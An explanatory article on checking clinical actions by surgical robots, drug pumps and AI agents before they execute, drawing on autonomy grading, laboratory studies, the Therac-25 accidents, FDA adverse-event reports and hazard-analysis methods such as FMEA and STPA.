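# Checking clinical actions by robots and AI before they execute

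## What does it mean to check a clinical action before it executes?

Many hospital machines act directly on patients. Surgical robots cut bone and soft tissue, infusion pumps push drugs into veins, and some robots lift or move patients. AI models have also begun to propose changes to medication. Staff can correct most mistakes these systems make, but a smaller group of actions can cause serious harm if they are wrong, especially when nobody can reverse the harm or there is no time to step in. These are high-consequence actions, such as cutting a bile duct or giving ten times the intended dose of an opioid.

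A gate is a check that a proposed action must pass before it executes. It can be software, a mechanical stop, a person with the authority to say no, or a combination of these. Engineers and clinicians use many names for gates, including interlock, dose limit, safety filter and sign-off.

### A robot about to mill bone

In one kind of hip replacement, the surgeon has to hollow out the top of the thigh bone so that a metal stem fits tightly inside it. Some robots do the hollowing themselves. Think Surgical's TSolution One has planning software that designs the procedure around the patient's anatomy. The robot then prepares the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutting tool (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*).

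The software first proposes a cut, using a scan to work out which bone to remove. The surgeon reviews the plan, changes it if necessary and approves it. In the operating room, before the cutter can move, the surgeon also registers the anatomy, which means showing the robot where the real bone lies so that the plan's coordinates match the patient's body.

Suppose the robot's controller also checks every movement command against the boundary of the approved cavity, and a sensor detects whether the bone has shifted. The controller allows a command that keeps the cutter inside the boundary at a sensible speed. If the command is too fast, the controller substitutes a slower one. If the bone has moved, the robot pauses until the surgeon has registered it again. If a command would drive the cutter through the wall of the bone, the controller blocks it. A gate can only allow an action, alter it,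 hold it for approval or refuse it.

If an action is refused, the system needs a fallback, which is what it does instead. Holding still is a good fallback when cutting bone, because the bone stays as the cutter left it. It would be a poor one for a robot halfway through closing off a bleeding vessel. Withdrawing might be even worse, and only handing over to the surgeon would help.

Besides a rule, a gate therefore needs a proposal in a form it can test, current information about the patient and the machine, the power to block, and a fallback. The information is the easiest part to overlook. If the registration is wrong by four millimetres, every command will still pass the boundary test, because the test and the plan use the same wrong bone position, and the robot will cut a well-shaped cavity in the wrong place. To catch that error, the gate would need evidence of the bone's position that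 does not come from the registration.

The four-millimetre case is a missed hazard, an unsafe action that the gate lets through. The opposite error is a false stop, in which the gate blocks a safe action. Designers can usually reduce one error by moving a threshold and accepting more of the other, but they cannot eliminate both. A false stop carries its own risk when the patient is under anaesthetic with an open incision.

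### Plans, steps and commands

The hip example has a gate at each end of the process. The surgeon approves the whole plan, with minutes or hours to think about it, and the controller tests single motor commands, which are too many and too fast for any person to review. A gate can also sit between these two, at the level of steps such as grasping, clipping and cutting. It checks whether the next step may begin, given the result of the previous one.

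An experiment on live rabbits in South Korea had gates at two of these levels. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) trained software to remove a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms, one of which carried an electrosurgical instrument that cuts tissue with electric current. The surgeon chose when the robot moved from one phase to the next. The robot could apply current only when five conditions were met at once: the software's request exceeded a threshold, the request came twice in succession, the jaw of the cutting instrument was closed, the system was armed, and an operator-controlled interlock permitted the activation.

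The list is a good example of a command-level gate and shows how narrow such a gate can be. The first two conditions filter out stray signals, the third concerns the instrument, and the last two let people veto the action. None of the five checks what is between the jaws. If the software had made a firm, repeated request to close them on the wrong tissue, only the operator could have stopped it.

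The same levels exist for drugs, with a dose or an order in place of a motor command. The US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) is funding AI agents that adjust the treatment of heart patients. According to TechTarget's *ARPA-H selects 6 teams for agentic cardiovascular AI program*, the company Updoc is building its agent on rules written by clinicians, which check every proposed action against approved protocols. Stanford University is to build a separate supervisory system that filters outliers, applies rules and then hands the case to an auditing AI agent. The Stanford system will be a gate if it reviews a recommendation before the patient's prescription changes, but a monitor if it reviews the record afterward.

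That distinction matters for surgery too. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Robot Performs Laparoscopic Surgery* discussed what an earlier suturing robot called STAR would need before it could operate on people, and put first a failsafe that would let the robot detect an error and redo the job. This is sensible for a badly placed stitch, but a cut duct can't be redone, so an alarm after the cut only helps somebody start the repair sooner.

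Testing before sale estimates how a device will behave over many cases, whereas a gate checks the case at hand, with this patient's anatomy and this morning's registration. A device needs both, partly because tests can measure the wrong thing. Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs of their software in a simulator before trying one on an animal. The usual easy test measures how closely the software's output matches recordings of a surgeon's movements, but designs with smaller errors on that test tended to behave less safely when they controlled the instruments.

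### Levels of autonomy

How much a gate has to do depends on how much the machine decides. Researchers grade this on a scale from 0 to 5. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) explains that the scale came to surgery from self-driving cars. Lee and colleagues defined the levels for surgical robots and applied them to every one they could find in the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The table summarizes their levels and gives the number of robots at each.

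| Level | Who settles the plan | Who moves the instrument | Robots found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Surgeon | Surgeon, with no robot | Outside the review |
| 1, robot assistance | Surgeon | Surgeon, continuously, through the robot | 42 (86%) |
| 2, task autonomy | Surgeon, who supplies the details of a preprogrammed task | Robot | 4 (8%) |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Robot proposes, surgeon selects or revises | Robot | 3 (6%) |
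| 4, high-level autonomy | Robot selects, surgeon approves | Robot, which also makes minor changes to the plan | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Robot, with no approval | Robot | 0 |

The team downloaded the FDA's records of devices cleared since January 2015 through the two routes open to moderate-risk devices, added a federal register of device identifiers, and ran the search twice in 2023. Removing duplicates left 37,981 records. One researcher screened these by hand, read 6,445 reports, and matched 1,620 of them to 49 distinct robots. The team graded each robot by its most advanced function. The three at level 3 were the TSolution One, the iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0, which is used for prostate biopsy, and the ARTAS iX, which harvests hair follicles.

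These percentages count robot models, so a model used in thousands of hospitals counts the same as one that few hospitals bought. A single reader made the selection, and the grades are based partly on manufacturers' websites. Only 19 of the 49 models had clinical test data, including all three at level 3.

Other writers grade the same machines differently. *Surgery 4.0* (Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal, 2026) puts bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye, and the lasers then cut the flap and reshape the cornea as a programmed sequence. It puts pacemakers and implanted defibrillators at level 5 "in all but name", because they sense, decide and act for years with no clinician involved. At the other extreme, the review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* places most commercial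 systems at level 0. The FDA's preferred term, robotically assisted surgical device, similarly implies that a practitioner is always in control.

The sources mostly agree on what the machines do, but they emphasise different parts of the task when grading autonomy. A technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which Nagy and Haidegger summarise, divides autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. When a robot mills bone, software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it, the robot executes it, and both surgeon and robot monitor the result. Lee and colleagues base the grade on selection, so the robot stays at level 3 because the surgeon still chooses or revises the plan. Gumbs and colleagues focus on execution, because the machine changes the tissue rather than the surgeon's hand.

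The gap is wider for eye lasers. A surgeon who sets the parameters of a programmed sequence fits the first team's definition of level 2, so the two groups can place the same procedure two levels apart on what looks like one scale. The groups also differ in scope. Lee's team left out radiation robots because they need no incision, while Gumbs's team includes radiosurgery among its examples of level 4.

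The stricter definitions are more useful for locating the gates. At levels 2, 3 and 4, a human decision still comes before the robot's action, and only level 5 removes it. Level 4 also requires the robot to revise its plan as it goes and call for the surgeon when its own uncertainty grows too large, which a fixed milling programme does not do. But the grades tend to obscure a valid point from Gumbs and colleagues, that a level 3 robot cuts by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. During the cut, the patient's protection has to come from the machine's own checks or from a person who is watching and can react in time. The grades don't measure how well surgeons approve plans or watch the robot.

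A grade also does not measure danger. Lee and colleagues concede that risk depends on the procedure, and Nagy and Haidegger propose separate scales for the difficulty of the task and of the surroundings. On their five-point scale for surroundings, bone scores 3 because it is rigid and a plan made from an earlier scan still fits it. Living soft tissue, which moves with breathing, bleeds and changes shape when cut, scores 5.

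### What hospitals use in late 2026

The typical surgical robot is still teleoperated. A surgeon controls the instruments from a console, and the robot copies the surgeon's hand movements. Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci system dominates the field; Yee and colleagues put its use at about 3.15 million procedures worldwide in 2025. Medtronic's Hugo and Johnson & Johnson's Ottava are newer systems that work on the same principle. The surgeon proposes and approves each movement in a single act, so any automatic gate has to work on the surgeon's own commands.

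Orthopaedic robots go further. The TSolution One mills bone by itself, while the smaller, related TMINI is a handheld tool that follows a plan and compensates for the movements of the surgeon's hand. A few machines also remove or sample soft tissue. The AquaBeam robot destroys patients' prostate tissue by itself with a jet of water, following a map that the surgeon completes beforehand. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, call it the first FDA-cleared robot to remove tissue autonomously. It performs one task in one organ, within limits that a surgeon has drawn.

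Ward robots mostly carry medicines, linen and laboratory samples. The surgical scale does not cover them. The hazards are that a heavy robot could injure a frail person or that a drug could arrive at the wrong bed.

### What only laboratories have shown

The machines above follow a programme or an operator's hand movements. Newer research concerns robots that learn to operate from examples and choose their movements based on camera images. The best-known result is the Surgical Robot Transformer-Hierarchy (SRT-H), which a team at Johns Hopkins University published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025. One part uses these images to produce an instruction in words, and a second part turns the instruction into arm movements.

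SRT-H performed the clipping and cutting phase of a gallbladder removal. Two tubes, a duct and an artery, connect the gallbladder to the body, and the surgeon has to close each with three clips and cut it before removing the organ. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the recordings its training was based on and divides the phase into 17 tasks. The first is to grasp the gallbladder. Each tube then takes eight more, which are to place three clips, make one cut, and return to the starting position after each clip and after the cut.

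The recordings contain more than 18,000 demonstrations, about 20 hours in total, on 34 pig gallbladders that were outside the animal but still attached to the liver. Roughly 5,150 of the demonstrations begin with an instrument in an odd position so that the software could learn to recover from a mistake. The team reports that two research assistants without clinical training in surgery operated the console after instruction from a surgical resident, although The Robot Report wrote that the system learned from videos of university surgeons.

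SRT-H completed the whole phase on all eight organs that it had not seen before, which news reports called "100% accuracy". Eight organs is a small sample. A robot that failed on one organ in four would still get through eight in a row about one time in ten. The task was also easier than it sounds. The organs were on a bench, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. In the recordings, people had already dissected the tissue and exposed the two tubes, a clamp kept bile from leaking, and the team set aside about a tenth of the organs because the duct and artery crossed or branched in unusual ways. A gate would be especially useful for unusual anatomy, because clipping or cutting the wrong tube cannot be undone.

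The rabbit experiment has since provided a harder test, in living animals. Yee and colleagues trained their software on 849 recordings of a surgeon's work in four live rabbits, then set the robot to operate on four others. It completed the appendectomy in three. The researchers do not claim full autonomy, because the part of the software meant to recognise the phase of the operation failed on endoscope images during live surgery, and the surgeon took over that task. They also found that earlier training on dead rabbits had not changed any of the software's decisions in the live ones. If that holds more widely, success on dead tissue, including SRT-H's, is weak evidence of what a robot will do in a patient.

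Earlier robots had also worked by themselves in live animals. STAR had joined bowel using hand-built planning software and markers on the tissue, and another group had used software trained in simulation for three assisting jobs in a live animal, including holding tissue aside and placing clips. By contrast, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) reports two gallbladder removals in live pigs by a humanoid robot. A senior surgeon controlled it from a console throughout, so the robot was new in shape but no more autonomous than a da Vinci.

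Shahid and colleagues reviewed 220 studies up to March 2026 and found no report of a robot autonomously performing surgery on a living person with a policy learned by reinforcement (trial and reward). Researchers have put far more work into what these robots can do than into safeguards that would stop them. Fewer than 3% of the applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification) or evaluation in line with regulation.

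Public funding now supports work towards the top of the scale. In August 2026 ARPA-H named seven teams for a programme on autonomous robots, chiefly for thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a blood vessel in the brain after a stroke. The case for autonomy is stronger here than in most of surgery, because only about 12% of the Americans who need the procedure receive it, half the population lives more than an hour from an advanced centre, and brain tissue dies during the journey. The agency has committed up to $175.3 million over five years. The teams must show autonomous functions in a benchtop or biological model after 24 months, and fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers after 60 months. The programme will end before any tests in living patients.

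The teams differ on how much human supervision a robot should have when it operates in an artery. ARPA-H describes entire interventions without direct human input, whereas Philips, which has an award of up to $33.7 million, describes technology that works under expert clinical supervision, according to IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026). Kitware, a software company, will build a shared simulator for testing four of the robots before they are sold, but this testing doesn't replace a check on each action before it executes.

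The team led by the University of California, San Diego, hopes to reduce the need for gating. A stiff catheter can puncture a vessel if the software steers it wrongly, so the team is building a soft robot that grows along the vessel like a vine. Elliot Hawkes, one of the engineers, describes the project in The Current's *Brain Surgery by Autonomous Robot?* (2026) as a bet that a robot can carry out the procedure without being able to injure the patient. Where possible, removing a hazard from the tool is better than checking for it a thousand times a second. A soft body would not remove every hazard, because a robot too soft to pierce an artery could still grow into the wrong one.

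## Which past harms could such a check have prevented?

For each accident on record, we can ask what information a check would have needed to stop the action, and how long before the harm that information could have been available. A check can often catch a wrong command to a working machine. Broken parts, wrong diagnoses and poor technique are much harder to catch, because the command itself may look normal.

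### The Therac-25

The best-documented case is the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Eleven hospitals and clinics in the US and Canada installed one, and between June 1985 and January 1987 six patients received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

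The machine produced a beam of electrons. For shallow tumours, the electrons went straight to the patient, and magnets swept the beam across the treatment area. For deeper tumours, the machine used a much stronger beam and put a target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into place. Using the X-ray beam setting with the turntable in any position other than the X-ray one was dangerous, because the strong beam would reach the patient with nothing to convert or spread it.

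This happened in Tyler, Texas, on 21 March 1986, in five steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, then moved on through the form. The software treated the entry as complete and set the beam for X-rays.
2. The software began setting the magnets that bend the beam, which took about 8 seconds. It should have looked for corrections throughout that time, but a programming error made it stop looking after the first of several short delays.
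3. The operator noticed her mistake, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the form before the 8 seconds were up.
4. A separate part of the software read the corrected entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Nothing in the software compared the turntable position with the beam setting. The screen showed "beam ready", and the operator pressed the key to fire.

The prescription was for 180 rads. Later simulations indicated a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, delivered in less than a second to a spot about a centimetre across. The machine shut down, displaying the message "Malfunction 54" and classifying the problem as a minor pause. It showed 6 of 202 units delivered, because the beam had overwhelmed the chambers that measured it. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The video and audio monitors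 were not working, so she could not see or hear the patient.

The first patient died five months after his overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received an overdose and died within three weeks.

A check could have prevented both overdoses by blocking the beam, using only the turntable's position and the beam setting. Both were available inside the machine before the operator pressed the key.

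An earlier model, the Therac-20, blocked unsafe treatments with mechanical interlocks and protective circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam independently of the software. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. In its 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25, AECL excluded programming errors, yet it put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no reason for the figure.

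The Therac-20 contained the same programming error as the Therac-25. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week when new students were using it. Leveson and Turner describe how he traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the form. Each time, the machine's protective circuits had kept the beam off. Accidents rarely provide such a close comparison, since the same error killed people on the Therac-25, which lacked this hardware gate.

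The last overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987, happened even though the software contained a check on the turntable. During set-up the program ran the same routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each pass, and the software checked the turntable's position only if the counter was not zero. The counter could not go above 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes. Leveson and Turner explain that the turntable was still in the position used for lining up the patient with a light, and the machine fired at full energy with no target in place.

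After Yakima, the FDA concluded that the machine's safety could not depend on software alone. AECL added a hardware interlock on the turntable and a circuit that shuts the beam off after a single unsafe pulse. The old shut-off took 0.3 seconds, and by then the patient had already received the overdose. But a hardware gate is independent only if software doesn't control it, and Leveson warned 30 years later in *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

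### Surgical robots

No surgical robot accident has had an equally detailed public investigation, but there are thousands of short reports. For *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015), Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues searched MAUDE, the FDA's public database of suspected device problems, for the years 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 reports involving surgical robots, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. They used software to sort the written descriptions and reviewed the results by hand.

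The table gives their counts for each kind of malfunction. The last column applies the test used above for the Therac-25. One event can appear in more than one row.

| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths | What a check would have had to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 | That a part was about to break |
| Electrical arcing, or burns and holes in instrument covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 | That the insulation had failed |
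| Unintended operation of instruments | 1,078 | 52 | 2 | That the movement did not match the surgeon's command |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 | Often known already, since the robot had detected a fault |
| Loss or blurring of the video image | 275 | 18 | 0 | That the surgeon could not see properly |
| Other | 5,026 | 31 | 1 | Too varied to say |

Unintended operation most closely resembles the Therac-25 accidents. In one heart bypass, a pair of forceps seemed to stick when the surgeon moved the controls, then jumped forward and punctured an artery. In another report, an arm jumped and its forceps tore the artery that runs behind the breastbone. To stop a jump, a check would have to compare the arm's actual movement with the commanded movement and brake the arm before its tip reached tissue, which may be only millimetres away.

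Even in these reports, the command was not always at fault. In 400 of the 1,078, something had broken, such as a cable or wire. If a cable snaps, the surgeon's command may be safe while the instrument does something else. A check that tests only commands would let that command through, and only a sensor on the arm could detect that the instrument had not followed it.

The robots already had such checks. The most frequent error codes in the reports arose when two sensors on the same joint gave different positions for it, and the robot then went into a safe state. But stopping also disrupted operations. In 330 of the 536 events with system errors, the team switched to surgery without the robot, and in 133 they postponed the operation. It isn't clear from the reports how many of these were false stops.

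Faults are much less disruptive when staff find them early. In 1,019 cases, someone detected the malfunction before the operation began, and only 22 of those operations had to be postponed or done without the robot. A check at the start of a procedure can therefore be stricter than one that acts while an instrument is inside the patient.

Checking commands before they execute could not have prevented most harms from broken and burnt instruments. Current can escape through a hole in an instrument's cover even when the surgeon's command to apply it is normal. The robot's software limits wear by blocking an instrument after ten uses, but it cannot detect a crack. Later evidence also points to the instruments. According to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, FDA reports on gynaecological operations from 2010 to 2020 mainly concerned accessories rather than the robot itself.

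Only 9 of the 144 reported deaths fell into any of the malfunction categories. The team read the 86 death reports from before 2013 and attributed 29 deaths to the patient's history or the inherent risks of surgery and 6 to staff mistakes. Another 27 reports gave no usable cause. With so much information missing, the study doesn't show how many deaths a better check would have prevented, but it gives no reason to expect a large number.

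### Mistakes by the surgeon

The same team read 410 injury reports and attributed 29 to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. Another 17 involved poor positioning of the patient, which can damage nerves even if the robot moves correctly.

A gate on a teleoperated robot could in principle refuse a bad hand movement, but it has to track which step the surgeon is performing. Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh (2019) demonstrated this in *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery*, using a laboratory robot that moved blocks as a stand-in for removing dead tissue. They recorded ten correct runs by five beginners and noted the highest and lowest jaw angles and instrument positions in each step. Then they fed false values into the robot's controls. The robot dropped the block if its jaws opened too wide while carrying it, and failed to release the block if they didn't open enough at the destination. A single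 limit for the whole task would miss one of these errors or refuse a correct movement.

The team reported that there was often enough time to correct the movement after it crossed a limit. In a follow-up study, *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020) trained monitoring software first to recognise the current gesture and then to judge whether it was going wrong. The monitor left an average of 1,693 milliseconds to react to faults the researchers injected into the block-moving task, and 57 milliseconds to react to human errors in recordings of practice suturing.

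A surgeon cannot read a warning and respond in 57 milliseconds, so the robot would have to stop itself. The monitor was also less accurate on human errors, with an F1 score of 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the injected faults. The F1 score combines missed hazards and false alarms into one number, where 1 is perfect. Many of the "errors" in suturing were signs of clumsiness, such as needing a second attempt to position the needle, so a robot that stopped at each of them would interrupt many harmless stitches.

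### AI-enabled devices in the operating room

Newer allegations concern devices that give surgeons information. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, examined the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning in 2021 to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points.

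In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, with at least 10 people injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were in the patient's head. One patient leaked fluid from around the brain, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two more had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain.

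Both stroke patients sued. One suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, said that the reports show only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and the FDA's reports don't establish a cause.

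Even if the claims are true, the usual kind of gate would not have helped, because the surgeon moved the instrument by hand and the software had no command to refuse. A check could only have warned the surgeon, perhaps seconds before the tip reached the artery. It would also have needed evidence of position from outside the system it was checking, as with the bone-milling robot's registration.

Outside the operating room, an error can cause harm without anyone giving a command. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's implanted heart monitors, which use AI to sort heart rhythms, failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic said that its review found only one missed event, that some of the others were display problems, and that no patient was harmed. When a monitor misses a dangerous rhythm, it proposes no action for a gate to block. A second reading of the signal might catch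 the error, but that would improve the diagnosis rather than check an action. Drug-dosing errors are different because an order or a pump setting is an explicit command.

### Why the reports cannot give rates

Alemzadeh's team divided the number of reports by the number of operations and estimated 83.4 injuries and deaths per 100,000 robotic procedures since 2007. They treated such figures as lower bounds because many events go unreported. For some years they had to estimate the number of procedures by measuring graphs in the manufacturer's investor presentations.

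The count of events is even less reliable. Reports of all kinds averaged about 550 per 100,000 procedures from 2004 to 2011, then reached about 1,000 in 2013. The rise may reflect changes in reporting rather than more dangerous robots. The manufacturer changed its reporting practices in 2012, and in early 2013 the FDA and the press raised concerns about robotic surgery. Of the 1,391 injury reports, 938 came in 2013. Those reports also changed the apparent causes of injury. Malfunctions featured in 62% of the injury reports that the team read from before 2013, but in only about a third of those from the whole period.

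Manufacturers and distributors sent about 98% of the robot reports in MAUDE, and the law requires manufacturers to report serious harm, so the database is not simply the collection of voluntary reports that people often describe. But nobody goes looking for cases. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, which used MAUDE to study a different device, adds that publicity can prompt extra reports, that one event can appear twice, and that the database does not record how often a device is used. Without usage figures, the rise in TruDi reports could reflect worse software, more operations or more attention.

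The reports also don't separate AI problems from other device problems. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* sorted them into 27 standard categories of device problem, one of which covers both ordinary programs and AI systems. Reuters found 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 on products in the FDA's list of AI devices, but only 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming.

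Recalls are easier to express as a rate, because the FDA knows how many devices it has authorised. Tuoi Tre News reported that researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. That is about twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. This suggests that problems surface soon after sale, though a recall doesn't show that anyone was hurt or that a check before execution would have helped.

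Better counts would have to come from hospitals. In November 2026 the patient-safety organisation ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track AI devices in use, and it is seeking US hospitals to help design the method (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA*, 2026). If those hospitals record every use as well as every failure, their records will show the total number of uses, which MAUDE lacks.

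## How are high-consequence actions identified?

Accident reports come too late for a new device, so designers have to work out beforehand which actions could do serious harm. Strictly checking every action would interrupt too much safe work with false stops.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The usual starting point is ISO 14971, the International Organization for Standardization's standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Manufacturers who follow it identify a device's hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. The current edition (ISO, 2019), which ISO confirmed in March 2025, covers software as well as hardware.

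MedDeviceGuide's *ISO 14971 Risk Management for Medical Devices* defines the standard's terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the opioid in an infusion pump. A hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes someone to the hazard, such as a pump running at ten times the right rate while connected to a patient. Harm is the injury itself. In this example, the patient stops breathing. Severity measures how bad the harm could be, and risk combines severity with the probability that the harm occurs. A gate on the pump leaves the hazard unchanged but prevents the hazardous situation by blocking the wrong rate before it reaches the patient.

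Wrong information is hard to classify in this scheme. Johner Institute's *hazard and hazardous situation* points out that a false number on a screen injures nobody directly and is only one link in a chain of causes. For the bone-milling robot, a bad registration is a cause, and a cutter in the wrong place is the hazardous situation. An analyst who lists the registration error as the hazard may overlook other ways the cutter could end up there.

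The probability of harm is harder to estimate than its severity. It depends on the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that the situation then injures someone. For hardware, engineers can often measure the first by running many copies of a part until they fail. Software doesn't wear out, but a programming error is present in every copy from the first day and has the same effect whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. The Therac-25's faulty counter behaved the same way every time, and the only element of chance was when the operator pressed the button. The triggering conditions are even harder to count for software that learns from examples, because nobody can list all the camera images that would mislead it.

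ISO's guidance on the standard (2020) treats these systematic faults separately from random ones and includes a clause on risks whose probability can't be estimated. Such risks are usually judged by severity alone, which is cautious but better than inventing a figure such as AECL's 1 in 100 billion. A severe hazard doesn't automatically rule a device out, because ISO says manufacturers must also weigh the remaining risk against the expected clinical benefit.

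### Failure mode and effects analysis

ISO 14971 lets manufacturers choose how they search for hazards. Many use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). BSI's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* traces this and other structured methods to the growth of aviation and aerospace and to fears about nuclear power. In FMEA, a team lists each part of a device or each step of a process, asks how it could fail, and records the cause and the effect. The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it occurs, and how hard it is to detect. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first.

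The weak point is multiplying the ranks, because they give only an order. A 10 is worse than a 5 but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose a bedside robot's pulling out the wrong line scores 10 for severity, 1 for occurrence and 3 for detection, while its bumping into a chair scores 2, 5 and 3. Both products are 30. Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology* describes the same problem for risk in general, where treating it as pure arithmetic can give a rare catastrophe the same score as a common nuisance. Ties are also frequent, because the thousand possible combinations of ranks yield only 120 different products.

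The detection rank can also mislead when a failure is easy to detect only after it has caused harm, as may happen with a wrongly cut bile duct. One remedy is to sort failures by severity first and use the other ranks only to order those of similar severity.

FMEA also starts from things that fail. In the Tyler accidents, the Therac-25's turntable and magnets did what the software told them to do, but the combination was dangerous. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods centred on components are less suited to finding unsafe interactions between people and machines.

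### STPA, from losses to unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. Nancy Leveson, who had reconstructed the Therac-25 accidents, developed it from the idea that accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, even if every part works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) divides the method into four steps. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015), co-authored by Leveson, shows how these steps work on the RAVEN II, an open-source research robot for teleoperated surgery.

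1. Name the losses and hazards. After reviewing almost 1,500 accident reports, the team chose three losses: a patient's death, a patient's injury, and costly damage to the robot. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that could lead to a loss. The team named three: arms that move to the wrong place, at the wrong speed or at the wrong time; arms that collide or come under strain; and a robot that stops responding.
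2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what commands each part and what feedback comes back. The surgeon's console sends the desired position to the control software, which sends commands to the motors. A separate safety processor controls the brakes. Each controller acts on its own record of the system's current state, and this record can be wrong.
3. Go through every command and find the circumstances that make it unsafe.
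4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about. The console might send bad data, for example, or the software's record of the joint positions might be out of date. This step also covers safe commands that the machine fails to carry out, perhaps because a cable has snapped.

The third step considers four kinds of unsafe control action:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The brakes stay off after someone presses the stop button |
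| Given when it causes a hazard | The motors receive a command while the surgeon's foot is off the pedal |
| Too early, too late or out of order | A radiographer starts an X-ray before the patient is still |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | A pump keeps up a high dose of insulin after glucose has begun to fall |

Analysts find these cases with a context table, which pairs each command with the possible states of everything else. The first two columns below simplify part of the RAVEN II team's table, and the third gives the rules that follow from them.

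| Command and context | Hazard | Rule that software could test |
|---|---|---|
| Motor command, when the requested joint position is far from the current one | The arm jumps | Refuse if the distance exceeds a limit |
| Motor command, when the tips of the two arms are very close | The arms collide | Refuse any movement that would close the gap |
| Motor command, when the software has registered the pedal as up but the safety processor has registered it as down | The arm moves when it should not | Refuse unless both records agree |
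| No brake, when someone has pressed stop | The arm keeps moving | Brake at once |

The team then tested the robot's existing safeguards by inserting faults into its software while it replayed a recorded surgical movement. They ran 2,146 trials across 45 scenarios. Most faults either had no visible effect or crashed the system before it could fully log any effect. In nine of the 23 scenarios with corrupted console inputs or faulty control calculations, the robot's check for excessive motor current detected the problem and stopped the arms. Another six led to unintended movement, a collision or broken cables. Most of the undetected hazards came from faulty communication between software and hardware, which typically left the robot unresponsive.

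The failures showed where checks were missing. The software checked the motor current, but no hardware tested the commands that reached the motors. The safety processor received no feedback from the motors or brakes, although the robot's original specification had required it. Nothing monitored the start-up routine, during which one injected fault drove an instrument into the floor of the work area.

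The RAVEN II is a laboratory robot, so these gaps are weak evidence about commercial robots, but the hazards do occur in hospitals. In one da Vinci report, the surgeon lost control of the arms about three and a half hours into a pancreas operation, and the team had to finish with open surgery.

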